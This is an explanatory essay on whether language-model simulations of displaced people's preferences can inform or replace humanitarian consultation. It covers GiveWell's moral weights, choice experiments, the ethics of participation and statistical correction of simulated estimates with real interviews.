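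Real people are less consistent than that, so analysts use a model in which the probability of choosing a package rises with its value. For two packages, A and B, the formula is

probability of choosing A = exp(value of A) ÷ (exp(value of A) + exp(value of B))

where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power of x. If both packages have the same value, the probability is 50%. If A is worth one unit more than B, it is 73%, and if A is worth one unit less, it is 27%.

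Suppose an agency offers families in a camp either a sack of flour or cash. When the cash is $10, 73% take the flour, and when it is $30, only 27% do. In a logit model, these shares mean that the flour is worth one unit more than $10 and one unit less than $30, so each dollar is worth 0.1 units. Families would be evenly split between the sack and $20. The model also predicts answers to questions that nobody asked, for example that 62% would take the flour over $15. If the agency pays $25 to buy and deliver each sack, families would get more value from receiving that money as cash.

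### Lives and incomes in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell, an American organization that recommends charities to donors, compares charities that prevent deaths with charities that hand out cash. It gives each outcome a number, called a moral weight, measured in units of the benefit of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Until 2019, GiveWell's staff set the weights. In August 2019, preventing the death of a child under five counted for 48 units and preventing the death of someone five or older counted for 85. Staff had thought that people might put adults first because families depend on their care and earnings.

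GiveWell then paid IDinsight, a research and advisory organization, to ask people similar to those the charities serve. IDinsight tried more than ten methods in rural Kenya in 2018 and kept the most reliable. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) places the main survey in Migori and Kilifi counties in Kenya and Jirapa and Karaga districts in Ghana. Between May and September 2019, interviewers questioned about 1,820 people there whose consumption averaged roughly $297 a year, according to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019). The grant was $474,374, or about $260 per person interviewed, and fieldwork made up less than a quarter of the budget in GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* (2019).

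In one part of the survey, interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years. They asked what people would pay, in small instalments, for a vaccine or medicine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000 for themselves or their child. The average willingness to pay was about $204 for a child under five and $169 for anyone older. Since 200 such reductions in risk add up to one death prevented, $204 implies a value of about $40,800 for a child's life. IDinsight divided this by $286, its estimate of what it costs to double one poor person's consumption for a year, which gives 143 in GiveWell's units.

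The other part was a choice experiment about the community. Programme A would save six young children and give $1,000 to each of five very poor families. Programme B would save five children and give $1,000 to each of a larger number of families. Interviewers kept raising that number to see when people would switch from A to B. Of the respondents, 54% switched at some point, 8% chose B every time, and 38% always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash.

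The table shows the value of preventing one death in GiveWell's units.

| Source of the weight | Child under five | Older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice experiment | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's revised weights, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

Both methods gave life a higher value than GiveWell's staff had, and both valued young children above older people. But the size of the figures depends heavily on how analysts treat the people who never switched, because the choice model needs a point at which someone is indifferent and these people have none. In Ghana, where 52% always chose to save the child, the choice experiment put a child's life at about $201,000. In Kenya, where 24% did, it came to about $14,500, or 51 units, which is almost the weight GiveWell's staff had already been using. Both estimates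 have margins of error several times their size.

People's reasons also differ from those a stranger might expect. In IDinsight's *Inside participants responses why choose to save lives over cash transfers*, Attah, a Ghanaian farmer, would save a sick child before giving money to the child's family, because the child could not go to anyone else for support. If an adult in the family were sick, he would choose the money. Ali, a guard in Kenya, preferred cash and said that "poverty is a disease that is worse than malaria". Patience, a Ghanaian woman with a leg disability, wanted fertilizer instead of money because she could use fertilizer only on the farm.

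### What GiveWell did with the answers

GiveWell raised both weights to 100, citing the survey and separate arguments for valuing health more highly relative to income. The change made little difference to how it divided its funding among charities that year.

By 2020 GiveWell had decided not to rely on the survey to compare the value of different ages. Some results made no sense, such as a much higher value for children of seven and eight than for those of six or nine. GiveWell surveyed about 70 of its largest donors instead. GiveWell (2020) gave the donors' answers 60% of the weight in its new figures and one staff member's earlier figures 10%. The other 30% went to years of life lost, a standard health measure that served partly as a stand-in for the survey. The donors' answers therefore counted for more than those of 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya. One reason was that the donors' answers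 were quick and easy to collect, which is also the main attraction of simulated respondents.

GiveWell (2025) still starts from a ratio of 100 to 1 between saving a life and doubling someone's consumption for a year. It then adjusts for age, so that preventing the death of a five-year-old now counts as much as 134 years of doubled consumption, and preventing that of a forty-year-old as much as 86. GiveWell staff say in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* that the ratio is part of the reason they have directed more money to health than to raising incomes, and that they are not satisfied with it.

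### Doubts about the method

Many respondents found it hard to compare small risks. Only 34% could say on the first try that a risk of 1 in 100 is greater than a risk of 2 in 1,000, although over 90% got it right after one or two explanations. IDinsight tested people on easier comparisons before asking about willingness to pay, and used only the answers of the 62% who passed.

People also did not offer twice as much for a medicine that cut their risk by 10 in 1,000 as for one that cut it by 5. In a pilot, making the vaccine 30 times as effective only about doubled what people would pay. The value of a life then depends on which risk reduction the interviewer asks about. If people offered $204 for the smaller reduction and $270 for the larger, they would value a life at about $40,800 on the first question and $27,000 on the second. Surveys in rich countries often have this problem too.

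Respondents may also have given the answers they thought they should give. Choosing cash over a child's life can look callous, and people in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine. GiveWell does not treat that behaviour as a true measure of what people value either, because they may not know how well the medicine works.

In 2025 GiveWell paid for pilots in Kenya and India to see whether better methods would help. Interviewers had people explain the questions back, gave them time to think, and tried ways of rewarding honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent, according to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still refused any amount of cash in place of a child's life, nearly the same share as in a different part of Kenya in 2019, which suggests that the refusals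 reflect real moral conviction and not just confusion. IDinsight recommended keeping the 2019 method for trade-offs between lives and money. When the choice was between cash and a young woman's access to contraception, almost nobody would take the cash.

These doubts make it harder to test a simulation against a survey. If a model's answers differ from the survey's, the model may be wrong about what people value, or it may only have failed to account for respondents' wish to look generous.

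### Cash, vouchers and goods

Abushama, Nigus and colleagues (2026), in *Intrahousehold preferences for humanitarian assistance*, asked households displaced by war in Sudan whether they preferred cash, goods or a mixture. Cash was the most popular option, but about half the respondents preferred goods or a mixture, so an agency that sent only cash would go against their wishes.

Women preferred goods more often than men did, by 7 percentage points on average, and the gap varied between states. Spouses who decided how the household used aid, particularly women, were more likely to want cash, while those with less say preferred goods. There was weaker evidence that people with poor access to markets, or who found it hard to resist spending, also preferred goods, as Patience did in Ghana.

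Vouchers fall between cash and goods, because people can choose what to buy but only from certain shops or products. Aker (2014) compared vouchers with cash of equal value in a randomized trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where agencies had used both to help people displaced by war. The vouchers changed what families bought but did not improve their food consumption or well-being, partly because families resold some of the goods. Reselling is evidence about preferences, since families content with the goods would have kept them. Cash was better value for money.

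Another trial gave Syrian refugees electronic cards from the World Food Programme. According to the Centre for Public Impact, one group could use the card only as a food voucher, another could only withdraw cash, and a third could do either or both. The third group chose with real money, which avoids the problem of hypothetical answers. In what appears to be the same trial, the consultancy BCG reports that households with cash shopped around for bargains and bought more food, and later better food. Both cash and voucher households spent about twice the value of the aid on food, so vouchers were not needed to make them buy food.

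### Language models on choice tasks

The best result for a language model on preferences comes from a study of Americans. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to read pairs of invented life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described a person's work, family, income and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers randomly varied the income, the age at death (between 60 and 90), and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health. They analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The model answered before anyone had published the human results, so it could not have memorized them.

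A person's choice matched the model's more often than it matched another person's. A model can achieve this by always naming the more popular life. If 70% of people prefer one of two lives, such a model agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two people picked at random agree 58% of the time. The estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the life most people preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs is more informative. The dollar values it put on a longer life and on avoiding hardship at work were within 50% of the human ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

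Consumer studies have had weaker results, some of them with much older models:

- In a study of laptops by Brand and colleagues, GPT-3.5's willingness to pay for storage and memory was 64% to 90% of the human figure, as *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports.
- Unadjusted GPT models often got willingness to pay badly wrong, and sometimes gave it the wrong sign, as if people would pay to avoid a feature they like. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) adds that training a model on real choices about a type of product corrected the signs and the rough sizes for that type.
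- Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, tested models as travel assistants and found that they generally paid more than people do. Describing the traveller as a student, or showing cheap past choices, lowered the figure, and a business persona or expensive past choices raised it.

In the second of these results, the improvement applied to the type of product the model had trained on. A relief package would be a new type for a model trained on choices about laptops. A model trained on earlier choices between flour and cash would have a better chance of predicting which aid people would choose, but few such choices are recorded in a form that a developer could use.

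*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (September 2026) reported that simulated participants in choice experiments with several attributes matched people's preferences fairly accurately when researchers looked at one attribute at a time. They did not consistently reproduce the whole packages that people chose, or what individuals chose. A simulation could thus be right that displaced families like cash and a distribution point close to home, but wrong about which families would accept less cash for a shorter walk, which is the kind of question choice experiments are meant to answer.

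Health researchers also measure trade-offs. In the time trade-off method, an interviewer finds how many years in full health a person considers as good as, say, ten years in poor health. If the answer is six, that state of health is worth 0.6, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 1,200 adults each valued ten states of health this way in 2023. The worst state scored −0.567, meaning that people considered it worse than being dead. Such a survey would be a demanding benchmark for a simulation, because the model would have to estimate how bad each state is, not just rank them.

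*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on an easier task, predicting choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. The 50 patients in its data were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers, so even a perfect score would show only that GPT-4 agreed with a statistical copy of the patients.

### Why preferences are harder to simulate than facts

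Unlike whether a family has clean water, whether it would choose water containers depends on what else an agency could give it, such as cash. Suppose flour costs $18 a sack in the camp market, and families value a delivered sack at $20 because delivery saves them the walk. A convoy then brings in a month's supply, and the price drops to $10. The families' sizes and their members' ages and sexes are the same as before, so their personas have not changed, but few would now choose a sack over $20 in cash.

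The choice also depends on trust, since a family that expects the next payment to arrive may prefer instalments, while one that has seen aid stop may want all the cash now. Small changes in circumstances can also affect what people choose. Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2026) offered poor households in rural Kenya a choice of when and how to receive cash transfers. Most preferred large payments to the small, regular ones typical of safety-net programmes, and some chose to wait for the money. Receiving it later in the year raised their income a year and a half afterwards, but a small change in how much cash they had when deciding changed their willingness to wait.

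A researcher could in principle put all this in the persona, but few surveys record who controls the aid inside the household, which the Sudanese study suggests is one of the most useful facts. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in other simulations, the most informative fifth of the traits carried about half the predictive information. Knowing who controls the aid may therefore be more useful than knowing twenty facts about age, schooling and housing.

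Models may also misjudge the value of money. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested how well four models could estimate people's satisfaction with their lives. All four understated how much satisfaction rises with income. A model with the same tendency would probably undervalue cash compared with goods or health care, although this was not a choice task.

A small error in estimating a trade-off can reverse a decision. In the flour example, real families were evenly split between a sack and $20. Suppose that in a simulation 88% take the sack over $10 and 45% take it over $30. The simulated majority matches the real one on both questions, but the simulated answers imply that a sack is worth about $28 to families, not $20. A sack costs the agency $25, so the simulated answers favour flour while the real ones favour cash.

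GiveWell's figures show how an error in one weight can change the ranking of aid programs. By its very rough estimate, $10,000 could prevent two children's deaths from malaria, correct clubfoot in eight children, or double 15 people's consumption for a year. With weights of 127 for preventing the death of a child aged one to four, 30 for preventing a lifetime of clubfoot, and 1 for doubling a person's consumption for a year, these come to 254, 240 and 15 units. If a simulation put the value of a young child's life 10% too low and left the other weights alone, malaria prevention would fall to 229 and clubfoot treatment would come first. Cash would stay last even if its weight were ten times higher. GPT-5.4 matched Americans to within 50%. An error that large would still leave cash last, but it could reverse the order of malaria prevention and clubfoot treatment.

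### A test with aid recipients

No published study appears to have compared a language model's choices between aid packages with those of people who receive aid. The closest work is the simulated Kenyan phone survey, which asked about aid but not about trade-offs, and UNHCR's survey of Syrian refugees in SimulacraBench, which has no published results.

A proper test would start with a choice experiment among displaced households. Each household would choose several times between packages that differ in cash, food, vouchers, delivery date and distance to the collection point. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the agency would pick one of each household's choices at random and deliver that package. It would also ask each household one question twice, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did, because a simulation cannot be expected to match a household's answers more closely than the household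 itself does when asked again.

The researchers would finalise the simulation's answers before the interviews began. They could run one version with personas alone and another that adds a few real choices to the prompt. *LLM-SAA* (2026) used six example decisions when simulating what people at a Philippine university would pay for chocolate. The researchers should also test whether either version predicts the interview answers better than the average from a recent choice experiment in a neighbouring camp, if there is one.

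Researchers should score a simulation mainly on the trade-offs it produces and the ranking of packages they imply at the agency's real costs, since two simulations with equally accurate choice shares can lead to different recommendations. They should calculate this score separately for women and men, for people who control the aid and people who do not, and for families near to and far from a market. At least one package should contain something the families have never been offered, to test whether the model can handle an unfamiliar attribute.

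The researchers should then return after prices have changed or a large delivery has arrived. If families now value a sack of flour at $10 but the simulation still predicts $20 when given the new prices, its output reflects what people usually say about food aid rather than what these families want.

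## What a consultation does besides collecting answers

Suppose that a simulation passed such a test, and predicted displaced families' choices correctly even after prices changed. An agency might then ask why it should go on interviewing people. The argument for stopping has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agencies consult people so that they can make better decisions about aid.
2. A simulation can inform those decisions well enough.
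3. A simulation costs less than a consultation and burdens nobody.
4. Agencies may therefore replace consultation with simulation.

Few people defend the argument this bluntly, and Albrecht presents personas like Amina mainly as a supplement to interviews. But an agency short of money could act on the argument without ever stating it.

An accurate simulation could replace consultation only if agencies consult people solely to inform decisions. Even if an opinion poll could predict an election perfectly, the government would still have to hold the election, because voters decide the result and don't just reveal it. If consultation is partly like a vote, even a perfectly accurate simulation cannot replace it.

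The premise about accuracy is also unproven for people in a crisis, since even the best model gave only as much information as a small number of real respondents on surveys that reach beyond rich countries. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that even a close match with survey answers would not show that a simulation predicts behaviour, because people often do not do what they say they will. Titus (2026), in *The Hard Truths Behavioral Science Must Face in Conflict Settings*, adds that behavioural scientists have developed most of their theories in stable places. Models are improving, though, so an objection that rests only on their errors may not last.

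### What agencies have promised

Aid organizations have committed themselves to more than gathering information. The main statement of what they owe people is CHS Alliance, Groupe URD and Sphere's *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability* (2024), a set of nine commitments that any organization can adopt. It defines participation as a process that allows people to play an active role in all decisions that affect them, and adds that it is voluntary. Organizations must also give people a safe way to complain and tell them what changed because of their feedback. Participation moved from the fourth commitment in the 2014 edition to the first in 2024, as *Commitments Comparison table between CHS 2014 and CHS 2024 editions* (2024) shows.

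One requirement is that organizations collect data that reflect people's diversity, but "in ways that minimise demands on them". A simulation that shortened the questionnaire would help meet this requirement, but it would not help with complaints or shared decisions, which need somebody from the community to take part.

UN agencies and large aid groups have made similar promises through the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum in which they coordinate. In IASC (2017), their heads committed to letting affected people, including the most marginalized, play an active role in decisions about their lives. IASC's more specific *Collective Accountability to Affected People (AAP) Framework* (2023) calls for country teams to involve people in carrying out needs assessments, to check the evidence and the planning priorities with them, and to report back on what agencies decided to do and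 not to do. The framework does not rule out drafting estimates with a model, but an agency that did so would still have to take them to the community for checking.

Agencies have not consistently faced consequences for ignoring these commitments, according to CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from more than 200 organizations. The largest humanitarian organizations have yet to verify their performance against the standard.

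### Needs that no questionnaire lists

In 2023 a household survey in Somalia found that people's priorities were food, shelter and health care. When a radio debate asked listeners an open question about their needs, they talked about peace, security and what communities could do themselves, according to IMPACT Initiatives' *Who defines our needs?* (2025). Acted reports that between the 2018 and 2019 rounds of one radio consultation, Somalis' priorities shifted from services such as health care and education towards peace, security and better government. People who text their views to a radio station are not a random sample, so the format of the question may explain only part of the difference. Still, Africa's Voices, a nonprofit that uses radio consultations, argues in Devex's *Using interactive radio to inform development programming* that a survey often fixes the answers in advance as well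 as the questions.

For its 2024 assessments in Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo, REACH added the HESPER scale, 26 questions that let people report which problems they themselves consider serious. In Congo, 54% named heavy drinking and harmful drug use, which do not count as a gap in the index REACH uses to measure need. In Mali, the largest gap on the index was in education (45% of households), compared with 28% for water and sanitation. Households themselves most often reported problems with water and sanitation (50%) and food (47%).

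REACH then showed both sets of results to 12 discussion groups in two Malian towns, and most participants thought the self-reported needs were closer to reality. People in Koro, who knew the aid system well, described their needs in the agencies' own categories. People in Kita, who had little experience of it, raised many problems that fitted none of those categories. People seem to learn from agencies which needs are worth mentioning. A model trained mostly on agencies' reports has probably learned the same thing, and would answer more like people in Koro than people in Kita.

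A researcher could also ask a model the open question and might well get the answer "peace". That would be a good reason to add that option to the questionnaire. But a model can produce any number of plausible worries, and only the residents can tell an agency which ones they have.

### Refusing, complaining and choosing

In the Central African Republic, villagers told an aid group that they needed their school rooms repaired. The group built latrines instead, and the villagers chased it away, according to Trumanitarian's *Less of the Same*, a podcast episode about what people in crises want from aid. A simulation might have predicted their anger if somebody had thought to ask, but it could not have made the group leave.

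Complaints differ from estimates because only a few people may know the facts. If an aid worker demands sex in return for food, the victim knows who did it. A model could estimate how common such abuse is, but even an accurate estimate would not identify the worker. An agency that stopped talking to people would lose these reports along with the survey answers.

People also settle priorities among themselves. Between July and September 2025, Ground Truth Solutions, an organization that asks people in crises what they think of the aid they get, held discussions in four provinces of Chad with the aid group Concern Worldwide and a Chadian research institute. Refugees, displaced people, returnees and their hosts proposed solutions, and representatives of the groups then met aid organizations to choose among the proposals. Ground Truth Solutions' report, *I ask you to involve us* (2025), describes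 the results. One refugee in Wadi Fira province said that only households of five or more could get a shelter, which left out people whose relatives had died on the way from Sudan. Other refugees proposed that families share shelters, or that agencies build a hangar to keep 50 people dry.

The proposal for a communal shelter carried weight because it came from people who would have to sleep there, and who were offering to give up space and privacy so that others could get out of the rain. Any planner or chatbot could think of the same idea, but an agency that imposed the hangar on the advice of a simulation would not have these people's agreement, and might get the same reception as the latrine builders.

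Real consultations can also leave people out. A refugee in another province asked agencies to work with the refugees' own statements "and not those of the camp managers". Simulation has an advantage over a meeting with three elders because a silicon sample includes widows and the poor by design, but the agency could get the same benefit by inviting the widows to the meeting.

### The case against artificial inclusion

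Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make a more general case against substitution. They reviewed 16 proposals, including three commercial products, for using models in place of human participants in research and AI development. Speed was a reason in 14 of them, lower costs in eight, more diverse data in eight, and protecting people from harm in six. Ten supported the idea with few reservations, and only one was mainly critical.

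The researchers first raise problems that better technology might solve. Models make things up, keep the attitudes of the period when they were trained, represent minority opinions poorly, and cannot supply non-verbal evidence such as reaction times.

Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with models conflicts with the values behind participation, however good the models become. In their view, a study should represent its participants' interests, respond when these change, and include participants, which means sharing power with them. A participant can withhold data, drop out, object or alert a newspaper. When a model takes that person's place, some of these powers pass to the model's developers and others disappear.

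Agnew and colleagues' last objection is that researchers interpret an answer partly by imagining themselves in the respondent's position, which is hard to do when the respondent is a model. They give the example of an alien that wanders into a laboratory and nudges the mouse, so that the computer records a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. Nobody would add this to the results, because nobody knows whether the alien prefers anything. A model is less foreign than the alien because it learned from human writing, but they think a researcher can imagine being in its position only to a very limited extent.

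One reply is that most surveys give respondents little power in the first place. A Kenyan who answers 26 minutes of fixed questions on the phone does not choose the questions or decide what an agency does with the answers. Agnew and colleagues themselves complain that much so-called participation is shallow. Replacing the phone survey would take little from respondents except the chance to refuse, so the objection about power is weak when simulation replaces routine questionnaires but strong when it replaces discussions like those in Chad.

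The objection about understanding also depends on the task. An agency that wants to know how many households lack clean water needs an accurate figure, which it can get without seeing the situation from those households' point of view. Understanding matters more when an answer is surprising. The Ghanaian woman who preferred fertilizer to money seemed to be making a mistake until she explained why. A model would also give a fluent reason, whether or not any real person held it.

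Agnew and colleagues allow some forms of substitution, provided that communities help set the agenda, supervise the models that stand in for them, and can object and seek redress. They add that some communities may want to give up their role, and that the way to find out is to ask them. The conflict is therefore less absolute than the researchers' language suggests, since it arises mainly when someone else decides to simulate a community. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) similarly objects to simulation only when it replaces participation. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) is stricter, at least for behavioural research, and concludes that models can complement human participants but cannot replace them.

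### Whose consent, and who can object

Anyone can refuse an interview, which keeps their answers out of the data. A simulation of the women in a camp contains no particular woman's answers, so none of them can withdraw from it. How researchers build the simulation determines whose agreement they need.

Some simulations use real people's records, as in the Hurricane Milton study, and those people should have agreed to this use. Consent to a needs assessment probably does not cover it, and many people do not know what happens to their answers. The African Mirror reports on interviews with 100 displaced people in Nigeria and South Sudan in 2021 and 2022, many of whom heard nothing back after data collection. When asked what happened to the data, a woman in South Sudan replied, "They didn't explain it to us."

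Other simulations use only public text and population statistics, so consent could only come from the group they portray, not from any individual. The Core Humanitarian Standard requires informed consent from people represented in communications, including fundraising. That would cover a character like Amina, who speaks to donors as a refugee. It less clearly covers an internal table of estimated percentages, and nobody expects the World Bank to get a village's approval before predicting its poverty rate. A reasonable rule might be that anyone speaking as a community needs its agreement, while anyone making estimates about it only has to tell it and give it a way to object.

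Someone has to consent for a group, and people often dispute who that should be. The refugee who distrusted the camp managers would not want them to approve a simulation on his behalf. Albrecht proposes giving refugee-led organizations the right to change a persona. These organizations may know the community far better than an agency does, but they have no mandate from refugees who never joined them.

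Simulation also makes objecting harder. People can correct an interviewer who misquotes them, but to dispute a simulated estimate, they have to know that it exists, understand how the agency is using it, and reach someone who has a duty to answer. They also need evidence, usually answers from real people. To make objecting easier, an agency could read its simulated estimates out on local radio, label them as simulated, take replies by text message, and promise to send interviewers wherever many people disagree.

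Without some arrangement like this, people have little recourse. Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, writes that people in a crisis have the least power to refuse a technology or contest its errors. Annan directs research at the International Rescue Committee, a large aid organization, and supports using AI. *Cognitive Digital Twins* warns that some institutions will prefer simulation because real participation is slower, costs more and meets more resistance.

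### When real consultation fails

The best argument for replacing real consultations with simulated respondents is the poor record of the real ones. Ground Truth Solutions' *Listening is Not Enough* (2022) describes research in which people saw even regular consultations as box-ticking when programmes did not change as a result. They still wanted to be heard. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, 94% thought it important that their community could influence how agencies provide aid, as did 80% in the Central African Republic. After more than 34,000 conversations in 12 countries, the same organisation's *What crisis affected communities need from a humanitarian reset* (2025) concluded that aid was not meeting people's greatest needs.

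Sattler (2026), in *Meg Sattler on Real “Accountability to Affected People”*, says that many people stop using agencies' feedback channels because nothing happens in response. Sattler runs Ground Truth Solutions, which exists to collect such views and so has a stake in this claim. But the claim is consistent with REACH's finding that few Somali households had been consulted about aid.

Trumanitarian describes Chad as a country where people feel respected and able to give feedback. However, Ground Truth Solutions' own bulletin on Chad reports that the share of people who do not know how to make a suggestion has been consistently high since 2018. Both could be true, since someone may feel free to talk to an aid worker without knowing of any formal channel.

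When a consultation changes nothing, the failure usually comes after the answers arrive. The villagers in the Central African Republic did tell the aid group about the school. Replacing such a consultation with a simulation would lose little and save people an hour, but the answers would go to the same managers, who would be under less pressure to act on them because nobody would be waiting for a reply. Alhaj (2026) argues in *Whose Perspective is in the Room?* that organizations should ask what changed because they listened, as well as whether they listened.

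Consultation sometimes changes the aid people receive. In Taragok, displaced people received seeds and tools after agencies acted on their feedback and persuaded local leaders to give them land. According to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, aid workers returned a year later, in October 2024, and heard that the harvest had been good and that families had been able to help their neighbours. Agencies choose which successes to publicize, and the harvest also depended on rain. Still, people who had earlier seen no obvious benefit from food aid received a different kind of help and could tell the agencies whether it had worked.

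Repeated surveys also tire people, but agencies could do much about this without a model. The IASC framework advises them to use existing data and avoid stand-alone surveys. For example, if five agencies each plan to ask 100 households the same questions, sharing one survey would spare 400 households.

Protecting people from harm is a better reason to simulate their answers. Armed men may punish people for talking to an outsider, and questions about violence can distress those who have lived through it. Agnew and colleagues accept that the technical flaws of models do not weaken this argument. But on the most sensitive subjects, an agency may not need an estimate. Under the IASC's guidelines on gender-based violence, staff should assume it is happening and act whether or not they have evidence. A simulated rate of such violence would add little, and nobody could safely check it.

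### When nobody can be asked

Even in a besieged town, an agency usually has some alternative to simulating residents. Some residents have escaped, others have relatives abroad who still reach them by phone, and there may be local volunteers. In Sudan, neighbourhood networks called Emergency Response Rooms pass on small amounts of cash and adapt quickly to what people need, according to Trumanitarian. An agency can ask such networks what is missing, or fund them and let people who live there decide.

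If even that is impossible, an official still has to guess what to load on the next convoy, and a model may produce a better guess. Using the simulation then takes no power away from anyone, because it replaces the official's guess rather than a consultation. The agency can also choose aid that depends less on the guess being right, such as a mixed load, or cash if the market still works, because families can then correct the agency's mistake themselves.

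Simulated answers could make it easier to accept that interviewers can't reach some communities. Suppose an assessment covers ten districts and interviewers reach seven. Agencies can point to the three blank areas on the map when they ask donors to pay for more field staff, or when they ask an armed group to let interviewers through. If simulated figures fill those gaps, the map looks finished. A donor may wonder why it should pay for access to places whose needs are already on the map, and the armed group can use the same argument to keep interviewers out.

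No one appears to have measured this effect, but consultation is already easy to cut. The CHS Alliance lists community engagement among the first functions cut in the current funding crisis. In ICVA and InterAction's *OCHA US Reserve Allocation Member Survey* (2026), several aid organizations reported that six-month grants left too little room for working with communities.

A simulation could also have the opposite effect. An estimate that half of a town is going hungry may attract more attention than a blank space and increase the pressure to open the road. But the people blocking the road could dismiss the estimate as invented more easily than they could dismiss 200 interviews. To limit the damage, the agency could leave simulated districts out of its totals, report that it had assessed seven districts out of ten, and print the date of the last real interview for each district.

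### AI tools that gather real answers

Language models can also reduce the work of listening to people. When Somali radio listeners reply to an open question in their own words, someone has to read all the messages. A model could sort them by subject while Somali speakers check a sample. If it puts a message in the wrong group, staff can reread what the listener wrote, which they couldn't do with a simulated message.

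The UN has used software to hold large online discussions in countries at war. Participants type answers to a question and then vote on some of the other participants' answers. The software estimates each answer's support across the whole group, including among people who did not see it. This is a form of imputation, but participants wrote every answer. More than 500 Yemenis took part in a two-day discussion in June 2020, and most supported a nationwide ceasefire. In Libya, the UN mission held similar discussions with about 1,000 people at a time. Most participants wanted national elections to go ahead as planned in December 2021, but the elections did not take place. Participants needed a phone or computer with an internet connection, so the discussions missed many of the people whom phone surveys miss.

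A model can also conduct the interview. It can ask a follow-up question when an answer is unclear, which a fixed questionnaire cannot do, and it can talk to thousands of people at once. Geiecke and Jaravel tested this in 2024 with interviews by text chat, and sociologists rated the transcripts about as highly as those of an average human expert. The interviewees were online in rich countries, whereas an interviewer for Ancuabe would have to understand spoken Makhuwa over a bad line. A model that handles a language poorly would cause trouble here too, but the person being interviewed can notice a misunderstanding and correct it.

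The International Rescue Committee uses AI to help answer people's questions rather than to survey them. Its information service, Signpost, has given individual guidance to nearly 591,000 people through moderators, many of whom are displaced themselves. Before using an AI assistant with them, the organization tested it for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya, while staff scored its draft answers for safety and for how well they suited people who had been through trauma. The share that passed rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because nearly a quarter of the answers still failed, a person checks every reply, and the most sensitive questions are not sent to the model.

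## Checking and correcting simulations with real interviews

Staff at the International Rescue Committee can usually judge a drafted reply to a refugee by reading it. Reading helps much less with a simulated estimate, because 45% of a camp wanting water looks as plausible as 60%. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, an agency has to ask some of the camp's residents, and it can then use their answers to correct the simulation.

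### Rectification

The usual correction, which needs a small random sample of interviews, is rectification, also known as prediction-powered inference:

corrected estimate = simulated average for the whole population + average gap (real minus simulated) among the people interviewed

Suppose a model simulates the answers of all 10,000 adults in a camp, and 45% of the simulated answers name water as the first need. Interviewers question 100 of the adults, and 60 name water. If the model had 45 of those same 100 people naming water, its figure for them was 15 points too low. Adding 15 points to the camp-wide 45% gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

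The interviews alone would also have given 60%, so the simulation has added nothing. It changes the estimate only when the simulated average for the people interviewed differs from the simulated average for the whole camp. Suppose these averages are 50% for the 100 people interviewed and 45% for the camp. By chance, the sample has a larger share of people the model predicts will want water, such as those who live far from a tap. If those predictions are right, 60% is probably too high for the camp. The gap between the real and simulated answers is now 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 55%.

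The model can be badly wrong about the overall level without affecting this result. If the model put everyone's chance of naming water another 20 points too low, the gap would grow by 20 points and the estimate would still be 55%. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that survey statisticians have long made the same correction with ordinary statistical models.

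If the model is a poor guide to who wants water, however, the difference between the sample and the camp is mostly noise, and adjusting for it makes the estimate worse. Statisticians therefore give the adjustment a weight, w, usually between 0 and 1:

corrected estimate = real average among the people interviewed + w × (simulated average for the whole population − simulated average for the people interviewed)

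A weight of 1 gives 55%, as before, a weight of 0.3 gives 58.5%, and a weight of 0 gives the interviews' 60%. The agency can estimate the best weight from the interviews. The best weight equals the correlation between real and simulated answers if they vary equally and there are many more simulated people than interviews.

### When the correction saves interviews

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much an agency gains. With the best weight and a very large number of simulated answers,

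error variance after correction = error variance of the interviews alone × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation, across individuals, between what people said and what the model predicted for them. The number of interviews needed for a given precision falls in the same proportion.

| Correlation ρ | Interviews saved | 100 interviews count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
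| 0.44 | 19% | 124 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 526 |

Weak correlations are almost useless because the formula squares them. Most of the correlations in earlier tests were weak. The answers of Wang's simulated Europeans correlated with those of real people from the same country at about 0.03, and the answers of the digital twins that Peng, Gui and colleagues tested correlated with those of the real people they were modeled on at about 0.20. Health questions are more promising. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5 mini's predictions of how Americans rate their own health correlated with the real answers at about 0.44.

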